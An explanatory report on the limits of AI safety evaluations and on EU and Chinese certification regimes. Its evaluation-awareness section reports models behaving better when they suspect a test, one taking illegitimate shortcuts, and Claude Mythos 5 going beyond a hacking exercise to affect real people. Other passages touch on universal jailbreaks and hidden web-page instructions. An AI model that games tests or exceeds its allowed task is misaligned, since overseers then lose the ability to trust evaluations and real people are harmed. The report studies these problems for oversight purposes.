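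The gap is real, but it is easy to overinterpret. The queries come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of ordinary conversations, and most people don't ask chatbots for malware, so a set of harmful requests ought to look different. A regulator would want to know whether the set resembles the requests of real criminals, and Kaur says plainly that the comparison cannot show this. That would take a large collection of genuine attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur argues that building one should come before making the existing benchmarks bigger. The comparison also measures only how the requests are worded, and a model might refuse the benchmark's version of a request as reliably as a criminal's version, even if the wording is very different.

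Kaur's more general point, which doesn't depend on data, is that a clean result limits the harm rate for requests drawn in the same way as the test's. It puts no limit on the rate for other requests unless there are grounds for linking the two. Wren's testers wrote only in English, but the office's staff will use three languages. Wren would have passed with the same score if it refused every harmful request in English and granted every one in any other language.

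The test result would carry over fairly well to the office if the laboratory had drawn its requests at random from the office's own logs and the office's work did not change much. Attackers are harder to plan for because they can look for whatever the testers left out.

### How hard the testers tried

A model that does nothing harmful in a test may be unable to, or the testers may not have found the way to make it. Whether they find it can depend on how long they look. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That is an improvement of roughly 40 times, but every system they tested remained vulnerable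 to some kind of bypass.

Suppose a certification scheme gave red-teamers one hour to break each of two models, and they broke the older one in that time but not the newer one. The newer model would pass, although a determined attacker could break it in an afternoon. The extra hours of work would deter some attackers, but the pass would show only that an attack takes longer than the test allowed.

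Tools can also change what a system can do. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, agents with access to search or code execution are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Wren's testers gave it no tools, so their result is weak evidence of what it could do with the office's web search.

Refusals also make it hard to find out what a model can do. If a model declines to plan a propaganda campaign, the tester doesn't learn how well it could have planned one. Developers get round this by testing a "helpful-only" variant, a version with less safety training that refuses less. Anthropic tested such a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 and found it slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1 at running a simulated covert influence operation (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). An outside laboratory can do the same only if the developer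 supplies the variant.

How much effort should go into getting the best performance from a model depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Hong and colleagues gave their participants four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Skilled users might have got more out of the same models, so the trial is a fair guide to what people with little training achieved in 2025 but a poor guide to what the models could have done.

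### When the model suspects a test

Some cars have recognised emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and language models can now recognise tests too. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they use the term whether or not the model is right about being tested.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), this work reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test.

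Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in all but 4% of episodes, so testers can no longer assume that it took their scenarios for ordinary work. This does not show that the model behaved better than it otherwise would have, or that it will behave worse with customers. It may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was being tested, and even a model that is sure it is in a test may behave exactly as it would elsewhere. With so few episodes free of the thought for comparison, it is hard to tell from the test alone whether the thought affects the model's behaviour.

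Other experiments have looked for that difference, with mixed results. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which researchers altered a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they suppressed thoughts about being tested and less common when they inserted them. This is good evidence that awareness helped cause the better behaviour in those models. peralice (2026) describes a simpler experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice began the prompt with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. The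 experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Elsewhere the effect is small or unclear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the easiest to get right. In one episode the model poured a liquid after reasoning that it was in a simulated test, that the correct answer might be to refuse, and that it was probably expected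 to pour anyway.

Developers could resolve more of this uncertainty than they do. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts. cheema (2026) criticizes the company in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for giving almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

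Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a way to state the problem exactly. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in ordinary use:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

Suppose a regulator will accept a model that schemes against its users in at most 10% of cases, and a model passes because it schemes in only 5% of test cases. If other evidence indicates that it schemes 20 percentage points more often in use, because it holds back when it recognises a test, then its rate in use is 25%. That is well over the limit, even though the test rate was calculated correctly.

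A larger test of the same kind would not have revealed this, as the paper proves with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. An evaluation that mixes the two settings equally and reports only the average gives both models 50%. Evaluators can tell them apart only by running the same tasks in both settings and reporting the results separately. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one way of behaving as soon as it infers that it is in a test, all its later answers depend on that decision and no longer count as independent trials.

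If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, whether or not it believed it was being tested. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model will do it in use. Most certificates would claim that a behaviour stays below a limit, and that claim may be false if the model tends to suppress the behaviour when it recognises a test.

An accident in AISI's own testing showed the same asymmetry. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that everything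 was simulated. But it also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The reason may be better training, in which case customers should see the improvement too, but if the newer models are better at recognising a test, customers may see much less of it.

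### Which version, with which safeguards

With AI products, it can be hard to say exactly what the laboratory tested. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A certificate for "the model" would not show which version was tested, and the two differ in their safeguards against the harms that matter most.

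Testers often switch safeguards off on purpose. AISI's hacking exercise ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models, and Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it applies in production. A clean result under these conditions is more reassuring, since safeguards should only make a model less likely to cause harm. A bad result may overstate the risk from the protected product. The danger for a buyer is that a model passes with its safeguards on and the supplier then builds a product without them.

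Models also change quickly. Two of the companies in the Hong trial released new models during its eight weeks, and the researchers added them as they came out. A newer version can be worse in some areas. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and on influence operations. A pass on influence operations for the older model would therefore be a poor guide to the newer one, though most buyers would probably assume an upgrade was at least as safe.

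Vishwarupe and colleagues want test reports to record the exact model version, the date of access, and the tools and settings, partly because a provider can change the model behind a name without telling anyone. Ulurmak and Kurban also call for tests that stay tied to a fixed version. For Wren, this would at least show that nobody had tested versions 2.2 and 2.3.

The tests that come closest to measuring real harm are also the slowest, so their results are the most likely to describe a model that customers no longer use. A laboratory can rerun 520 prompts in an afternoon, but it can't repeat an eight-week trial with 153 people for every update.

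### Is a theory of the model necessary?

Better testing might reduce all the problems described so far. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that there is a more fundamental one. They say regulators think of AI benchmarks as something like crash tests. But engineers understand what causes damage in a crash, so they can use a crash test to draw conclusions about crashes nobody has staged. For example, a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request determine a language model's answer, so nobody can tell which untested requests a test result applies to. They conclude that without such a theory, rules that rely on benchmarks give false assurance and will certify unsafe systems.

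Their experiment used 160 harmful requests from an existing safety suite, each in 20 versions that kept the meaning and changed only details such as capital letters and the introductory sentence. They tested them on 11 open models, most of them small. One model refused to list methods of suicide after one introduction but listed them after another that meant the same. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

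Regulators approve many products that nobody fully understands. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still argue about how it works. Kaur uses the history of medicine to make a similar point. Early drug regulators took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Trials then had to be larger and planned in advance, and each claim was limited to what its trial could support. Trials remained in use even though biologists had not explained every drug.

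This reply defeats the strong version of the argument, because a causal theory is only one way to get from tested cases to untested ones, and sampling from the right population is another. The experiment tried 20 wordings and found that a score from one wording is unreliable. A laboratory could do the same and report the spread. The spread is not always large, since five percentage points on 160 requests is a difference of eight requests.

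Drug trials can do without a theory only because they meet other conditions, which AI benchmarks mostly don't. A trial enrols people like those who will take the drug, whereas Kaur could find no public collection of real attacks to sample from. A good trial measures illness or death where it can. If it uses a substitute, such as blood pressure, researchers must first show that the substitute predicts the outcome in those patients, and the Hong trial suggests that biology benchmarks can fail badly as substitutes. The pill a pharmacist sells is chemically the same as the one in the trial, but an AI system in use may differ from the one tested. Patients who know what they are taking may also respond differently, so researchers hide it from them when they can, but nobody has a dependable way to hide a test from a model like Mythos 5.2.

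Stanovsky and colleagues' own proposal also relies on observation. For high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, they would require human oversight and audits of the system's real-world outputs. For lower-risk uses, they would accept clear warnings to users. An audit of real outputs doesn't involve a causal theory either. It examines the deployed version on the requests it actually receives, but it finds some harms only after they have happened.

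The argument that a pass may not hold is strongest where someone is trying to cause harm. Nobody is searching for the one patient in whom lithium will fail, but an attacker can try thousands of wordings on a language model and keep the one that works. An average over a sample of requests is then a poor measure of the risk, however well the laboratory chose the sample.

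## The European Union's presumption of conformity

Officials have to decide which AI products companies may sell, even if they share the doubts raised so far about AI tests. In the European Union, much of that decision will rest on the presumption of conformity, which a company gains by following a standard that the EU has formally recognised.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and applies many of its heaviest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, and Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, including biometrics, hiring and access to public benefits. Others are high-risk because they belong to products that older EU laws regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. If the benefits office is in an EU city and its assistant helps staff judge who is entitled to a benefit, that use is on the list. The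 supplier is then the "provider", the company that must show that the assistant complies, even though a different company built Wren.

### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The process starts with general requirements in the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires providers to test them against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand to suit the system's purpose, but neither article gives numerical values. EU product law has followed this pattern since 1985, when lawmakers began to confine legislation to essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

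The Commission requests the details from the standards organisations. For the AI Act, it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, in 2023, before the Act's text was final, and replaced that request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), whose experts join through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. At the time of the reply, seven Commission officials followed the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they neither vote nor draft. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

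The Commission then assesses the finished standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and suitable for demonstrating compliance, and its requirements must concern the product's design and properties, not the maker's competence or resources. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

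A test of a language model could easily be reproducible and still predict little, as Wren's 520 requests in English show. Suitability is harder for the Commission's reviewers to judge than reproducibility, and judging it requires evidence that the test's results hold in real use.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Until then the standard has no legal effect under the Act. A member state or the European Parliament can object after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

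Under Article 40, meeting a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that" the standard covers the legal requirement. In a page of questions and answers, the European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The reply to the Ombudsman less carefully describes manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", but an authority with good evidence can still rebut the presumption. A provider can also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but must then make the whole argument itself.

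The presumption works mainly between companies and regulators. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the presumption for products made to a harmonised standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was fit for use. The case concerned an older law on construction products, but if the benefits office's assistant failed and the supplier pointed to a standard, the office could probably use the same argument.

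### EN 18286, the first standard cited

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Both dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* uses the sentence "This standard changes everything" to introduce the standard.

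EN 18286 sets out how an organisation should build and run a quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. Article 17 lists thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for handling data, a system for reporting serious incidents, and a statement of who in the company is responsible for what. Another element is a set of procedures for testing the product before, during and after development, including how often staff must run the tests. A provider can meet this part of Article 17 by having suitable test procedures and following them, whatever the results, though the results matter under other articles.

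If the supplier of the benefits assistant follows EN 18286, an authority must therefore presume that the supplier has a proper routine for testing, but need not presume that the assistant passed any test or that the tests could predict how it would treat claimants. An inspector can approve a company's quality system without examining the product, as happened with one French company's breast implants.

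Even as a process standard, EN 18286 demands more than ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, to which many AI companies are already certified. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but decided against it because its aims and definition of risk differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation usually relates to its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A company could therefore manage its commercial risks well and still neglect the people its product rejects. BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, compared the texts and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents under the Act or communicating with the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company choose which controls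 to apply.

EN 18286 is the first AI standard to clear the Commission's checklist, but it fits the checklist poorly. Under the checklist, standards should set requirements for the product, and reviewers should keep out matters such as the provider's organisation, staff and resources. EN 18286 was written for Article 17, which is about the provider, so it can hardly avoid those matters. The Commission had little choice, because the Act itself requires a management system.

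Annex ZA of the standard shows how far the presumption extends by matching the legal requirements to the standard's clauses. A requirement with no matching clause gets no presumption from that standard. EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, was the response to one item in the Commission's request. The Commission asked for other standards on risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. A provider whose quality management system conforms to EN 18286 would therefore still have to show separately that its product is accurate enough.

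Announcements of the standard obscure this limit. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement about the European consumer body ANEC, which helped to draft EN 18286. It says that consumers will get stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI, and that the standard "also addresses measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality, and cybersecurity". A management system must include procedures on these subjects, but a hurried buyer could easily conclude that a company following EN 18286 has a presumption of conformity on all of them.

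The presumption may not legally extend to Article 17. Article 40 attaches it to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The recitals to the European Commission's standardisation request also mention a presumption only for Articles 9 to 15. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, added a paragraph to Article 40 that mentions a presumption for both sections. However, that paragraph concerns future standards that combine the Act with other product laws, and it leaves the original sentence unchanged. Regulators will probably treat EN 18286 as giving a presumption for Article 17, because the Commission cited it for that purpose, but a court that read Article 40 literally could disagree.

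### Presumptions from data and from cybersecurity

Article 42 adds presumptions that do not depend on a harmonised standard. Under one, the authorities presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting where people will use it. Article 10(4) requires the provider to take account of those same features of the setting, so the presumption gives the provider little beyond what it has already had to show.

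Article 42 addresses a weakness of Wren's test, which used only English requests although the office works in three languages. A supplier that wanted the presumption would need training and test data that reflected the office's actual languages and claimants. Article 42 does not require a minimum score, however. An assistant that performed badly on such data would still get the presumption for its data, but it would also have to meet Article 15 on accuracy.

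A provider with a certificate or statement of conformity under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as the document covers them. The 2026 amendments add a rule for products that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements. If those products meet the conditions in that law, the authorities must deem them to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. A recital limits this to what the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. The amendment uses "deemed" where the older paragraphs use "presumed", and lawyers usually read "deemed" as harder to rebut.

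This could matter for language models, because "cybersecurity" covers several different problems. Article 15 includes attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. A developer with excellent password protection and timely security updates could still have a model that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Readers of the certificate have to check whether the assessor looked for this weakness.

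### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the provider assesses its own product in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including public benefits. The supplier of the assistant would check its quality management system against Article 17, compare its technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it had developed the product as the file describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. An official who sees the mark on a tender may not realise that it reflects the supplier's own declaration rather than certification.

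Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. For these systems, fully applying cited standards supports a presumption of conformity and also lets the provider choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for outside assessments. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.

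Products covered by older EU laws follow the assessment procedure in those laws. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option, but only for a manufacturer that has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, covering every requirement in Section 2. EN 18286 would not be enough, because it covers quality management systems, which are a Section 3 requirement.

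The rule is reasonable for mature technology. Where engineers agree on how to test a lift's brakes, the manufacturer can run the tests, and an outside inspector adds cost but little knowledge. For AI, the same rule could end outside inspection too early. Once the Commission has cited a full set of standards, a biometrics company may choose to assess itself, even if the tests in those standards predict real performance poorly.

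When a notified body does take part, it examines the technical file under Annex VII of the Act and can get access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the model. The certificate must identify the system and state any conditions on its validity, which could include limits such as "tested in English only". It is not yet known whether notified bodies will record such limits.

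A provider that assesses its own system must still document some of the limits on its test results. The technical file must contain the test procedures, the measures used, the main features of the test data, and signed and dated test reports. The instructions for use must give the buyer the tested levels of accuracy and robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The benefits office would therefore receive these instructions along with the CE mark, and a careful official could learn from them that nobody had tested the assistant in the office's third language. Under the 2026 amendments, smaller companies may provide the technical file on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. In those cases, the amount of detail about testing that reaches an inspector will depend partly on how the Commission designs the form.

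The supplier also faces the difficulty of vouching for a product whose most important part came from another company. Under Article 25, it and the maker of Wren must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier needs. Under the European Union's amendments, if somebody else turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the company must tell the new provider about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. A cautious company may avoid this duty by putting such a prohibition in its terms of sale.

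### Expiry, updates and dangerous products that comply

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products under the older laws and at most four years for the uses in Annex III. The notified body can extend it for further periods after a reassessment. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem in time. The time limits don't apply to self-assessed products, because they receive no certificate.

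A developer may replace a language model several times in four years. The Act deals with this by requiring the provider to carry out a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the product's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications.

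Suppose the supplier replaces Wren 2.1 with Wren 2.2. If it had not planned the switch and the new version fails a requirement that the old one met, the assistant needs a new assessment. But the supplier can only find out whether compliance has changed by testing the new version, so it must do much of the assessment before it knows whether one is required. A conscientious supplier would rerun its tests at every update. If a supplier called the update routine and skipped the tests, people outside the company would probably not notice until something went wrong.

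An authority can act even against a product that meets every requirement. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already on sale, evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, Article 82 requires the authority to make the company remove the risk. The Commission then reviews what the national authority did. This power is the Act's best safeguard against a pass protecting a harmful product, because it applies whether or not the presumption of conformity was correct.

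The weakness is that the authority first needs evidence of the risk from complaints, incident reports or the provider's own monitoring, and by then the system has been in use. The authority may also have to rely on a different regulator. The European Union's amendments give the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The benefits assistant would stay with the national authority because its supplier did not build Wren. If Wren's maker had supplied the assistant, the case would go to the AI Office.

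### The later deadlines and the missing standards

EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity with a duty that does not yet apply to anyone. Providers of high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to standards and national authorities being behind schedule. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

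The benefits office could wait even longer. The amended Act generally exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date, unless its design later changes significantly. A recital extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model if the company lawfully sold at least one before that date. Systems meant for public authorities must meet the requirements by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. If the office bought its assistant in November 2026 and the supplier made no significant design changes, the supplier would have more than three and a half years to comply.

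CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks and says the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come. The Commission has also requested standards on accuracy and robustness, according to its questions and answers. These standards might contain actual tests or rules for choosing them, so they matter most for what a passed evaluation will be worth. Until the Commission cites them, a provider has to argue directly from the words of the Act that its product is accurate and robust enough.

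The Commission could also write the missing rules itself under Article 41, as "common specifications" that give the same kind of presumption as a standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The amending regulation now directs the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time.

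The delay is defensible. If the duties had applied in August 2026, companies would have had no cited standard to follow and would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, at the risk of a fine. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an annotated copy, gives the maximum fine for most breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The burden of the delay falls on people who apply for jobs or benefits, who will deal with these systems for at least another sixteen months without the protection the Act had promised them.

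### What signing the code of practice brings

Wren itself is a general-purpose AI model, which companies can build into many products. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on the makers of such models. All must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Most must also document their models, though the Act exempts many free and open-source ones. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies chiefly by a computing threshold, must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks.

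No harmonised standard covers these duties yet. Until one does, Article 53 lets developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The code is a voluntary document that independent experts drew up in 2025 and the Commission has endorsed. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Signing the code has practical advantages. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission said that its oversight of signatories would concentrate on whether they kept to the code, and that other companies might receive more requests for information. It must also consider a developer's commitments under the code when setting a fine. A developer that signs knows roughly what the regulator will ask for, which is valuable because the law specifies only "state of the art".

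But a code does not shift the burden of proof. The amending regulation is explicit that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Suppose the Commission suspects that Wren's maker has ignored a serious risk. If the maker had followed a cited standard that covered the duty, the Commission would have to disprove compliance. If the maker followed the code instead, it can offer its adherence as evidence, which the Commission can weigh against everything else it knows. The 2026 amendments make this difference clearer. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

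In practice, adherence to the code may come to feel much like a presumption of conformity. A regulator that mostly checks adherence will seldom reconsider whether the code's methods are good enough, unless an incident forces it to. The code's weaker legal status is still an advantage in a fast-moving field, because the Commission can act on new evidence without first overturning a presumption.

The code contains rules on testing models, but also many on running a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the code's commitments. Developers must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. They must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy "risk culture". These precautions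 are sensible, but like EN 18286 they concern the organisation rather than the model.

### Private committees and public questions

Supporters of standards say that a statute cannot describe how to log an AI system's decisions or sample its test data, and that any such description would soon be out of date. A committee of specialists can go into detail and revise its text without new legislation. Standards also give companies legal certainty. A small supplier can follow a standard instead of paying lawyers to predict what a regulator will consider appropriate, and it can sell in every EU country on the same basis. Since standards are voluntary, a company with a better method may use that instead.

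Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It pointed out that the Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that the people who write them should work as openly as lawmakers. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working papers. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards.

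The Commission replied that writing standards takes industrial expertise and that industry will be their main user. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on the quality management standard, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU also pays such organisations to take part in all kinds of standards work. ANEC, for example, receives €1.37 million a year on average, and the trade unions receive €366,000.

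These figures only partly answer the charge. The Commission has no official statistics on the committee's make-up, and the online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check how many "independent" consultants work for technology companies. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, because a company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting for years. The Commission concedes that consumer and union groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

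The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced that it had asked for more openness in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards that form part of EU law, so anyone should be able to ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286. The drafts and minutes that would explain how its content was chosen remain confidential.

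Some technical choices are also decisions about people's rights, a harder problem that openness would not solve. Examples include how many eligible claimants the benefits assistant may wrongly flag as ineligible, and whether it may make this mistake more often with one ethnic group than with another. If a committee writes a number into the standard, private experts have answered a question that belongs to a legislature, and if it writes only a procedure for choosing the number, the supplier answers it. The Commission's checklist makes this worse by requiring a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and also to avoid interpreting the law, which is impossible when the law uses a word like "appropriate".

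The Commission says in its defence that it reviews every standard before citing it and that elected bodies can object afterwards. But it also says that it may not interfere with the technical content, so it can reject an error rate it thinks too high but cannot write in a lower one. Limits of this kind would fit better in common specifications, which the Commission would have to adopt publicly and answer for. Standards bodies are better placed to say how a company should draw a sample, count its trials and report the uncertainty.

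Critics also object that AI measurement is too immature to write into law, which is truer of some products than of others. To measure how often an assistant misjudges eligibility, a supplier can compare its answers with several thousand past cases decided by experienced staff, and statisticians have long known how to do this well. Nobody can measure nearly as reliably how often a determined attacker will succeed against a language model. An accuracy standard could reasonably specify a test and a minimum sample. If a robustness standard did the same for attacks, any company whose model withstood last year's methods would receive a presumption of conformity.

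## China's numerical pass marks for generative AI

China's standard-writers have set several numerical pass marks for generative AI, while Europe's have yet to put a number on "appropriate" accuracy. The main Chinese mark requires at least 90% of a model's answers in a prescribed test to be acceptable. Companies use the standard containing this mark when they file a new service with the authorities.

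### Which services have to file

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before launch. This probably covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" system, in which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial office.

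A company that builds an application on a model someone else has already filed only registers the application with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's public notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filed services and 105 registered applications for the end of 2024.

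Each application must show users the name of the model and an official number. Suppose Wren's maker filed it in China, and another company used it to build a public adviser on benefits that could search the web. That company would have to display Wren's name and the number, but it would not have to show Wren's score or indicate that the search tool was new.

Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who writes that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* also likens the process to a licensing regime. Both views could be right if officials ask less of a small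 application than of a new model.

### A recommended standard

The standard is GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a recommended standard, as the "T" in its name indicates, while *Boiling the Frog* (2026) lists it among the things providers "must satisfy". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), helps explain the difference. Its introduction says the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A company may not be legally bound to follow the standard, but the officials who handle its filing can use it as a reference.

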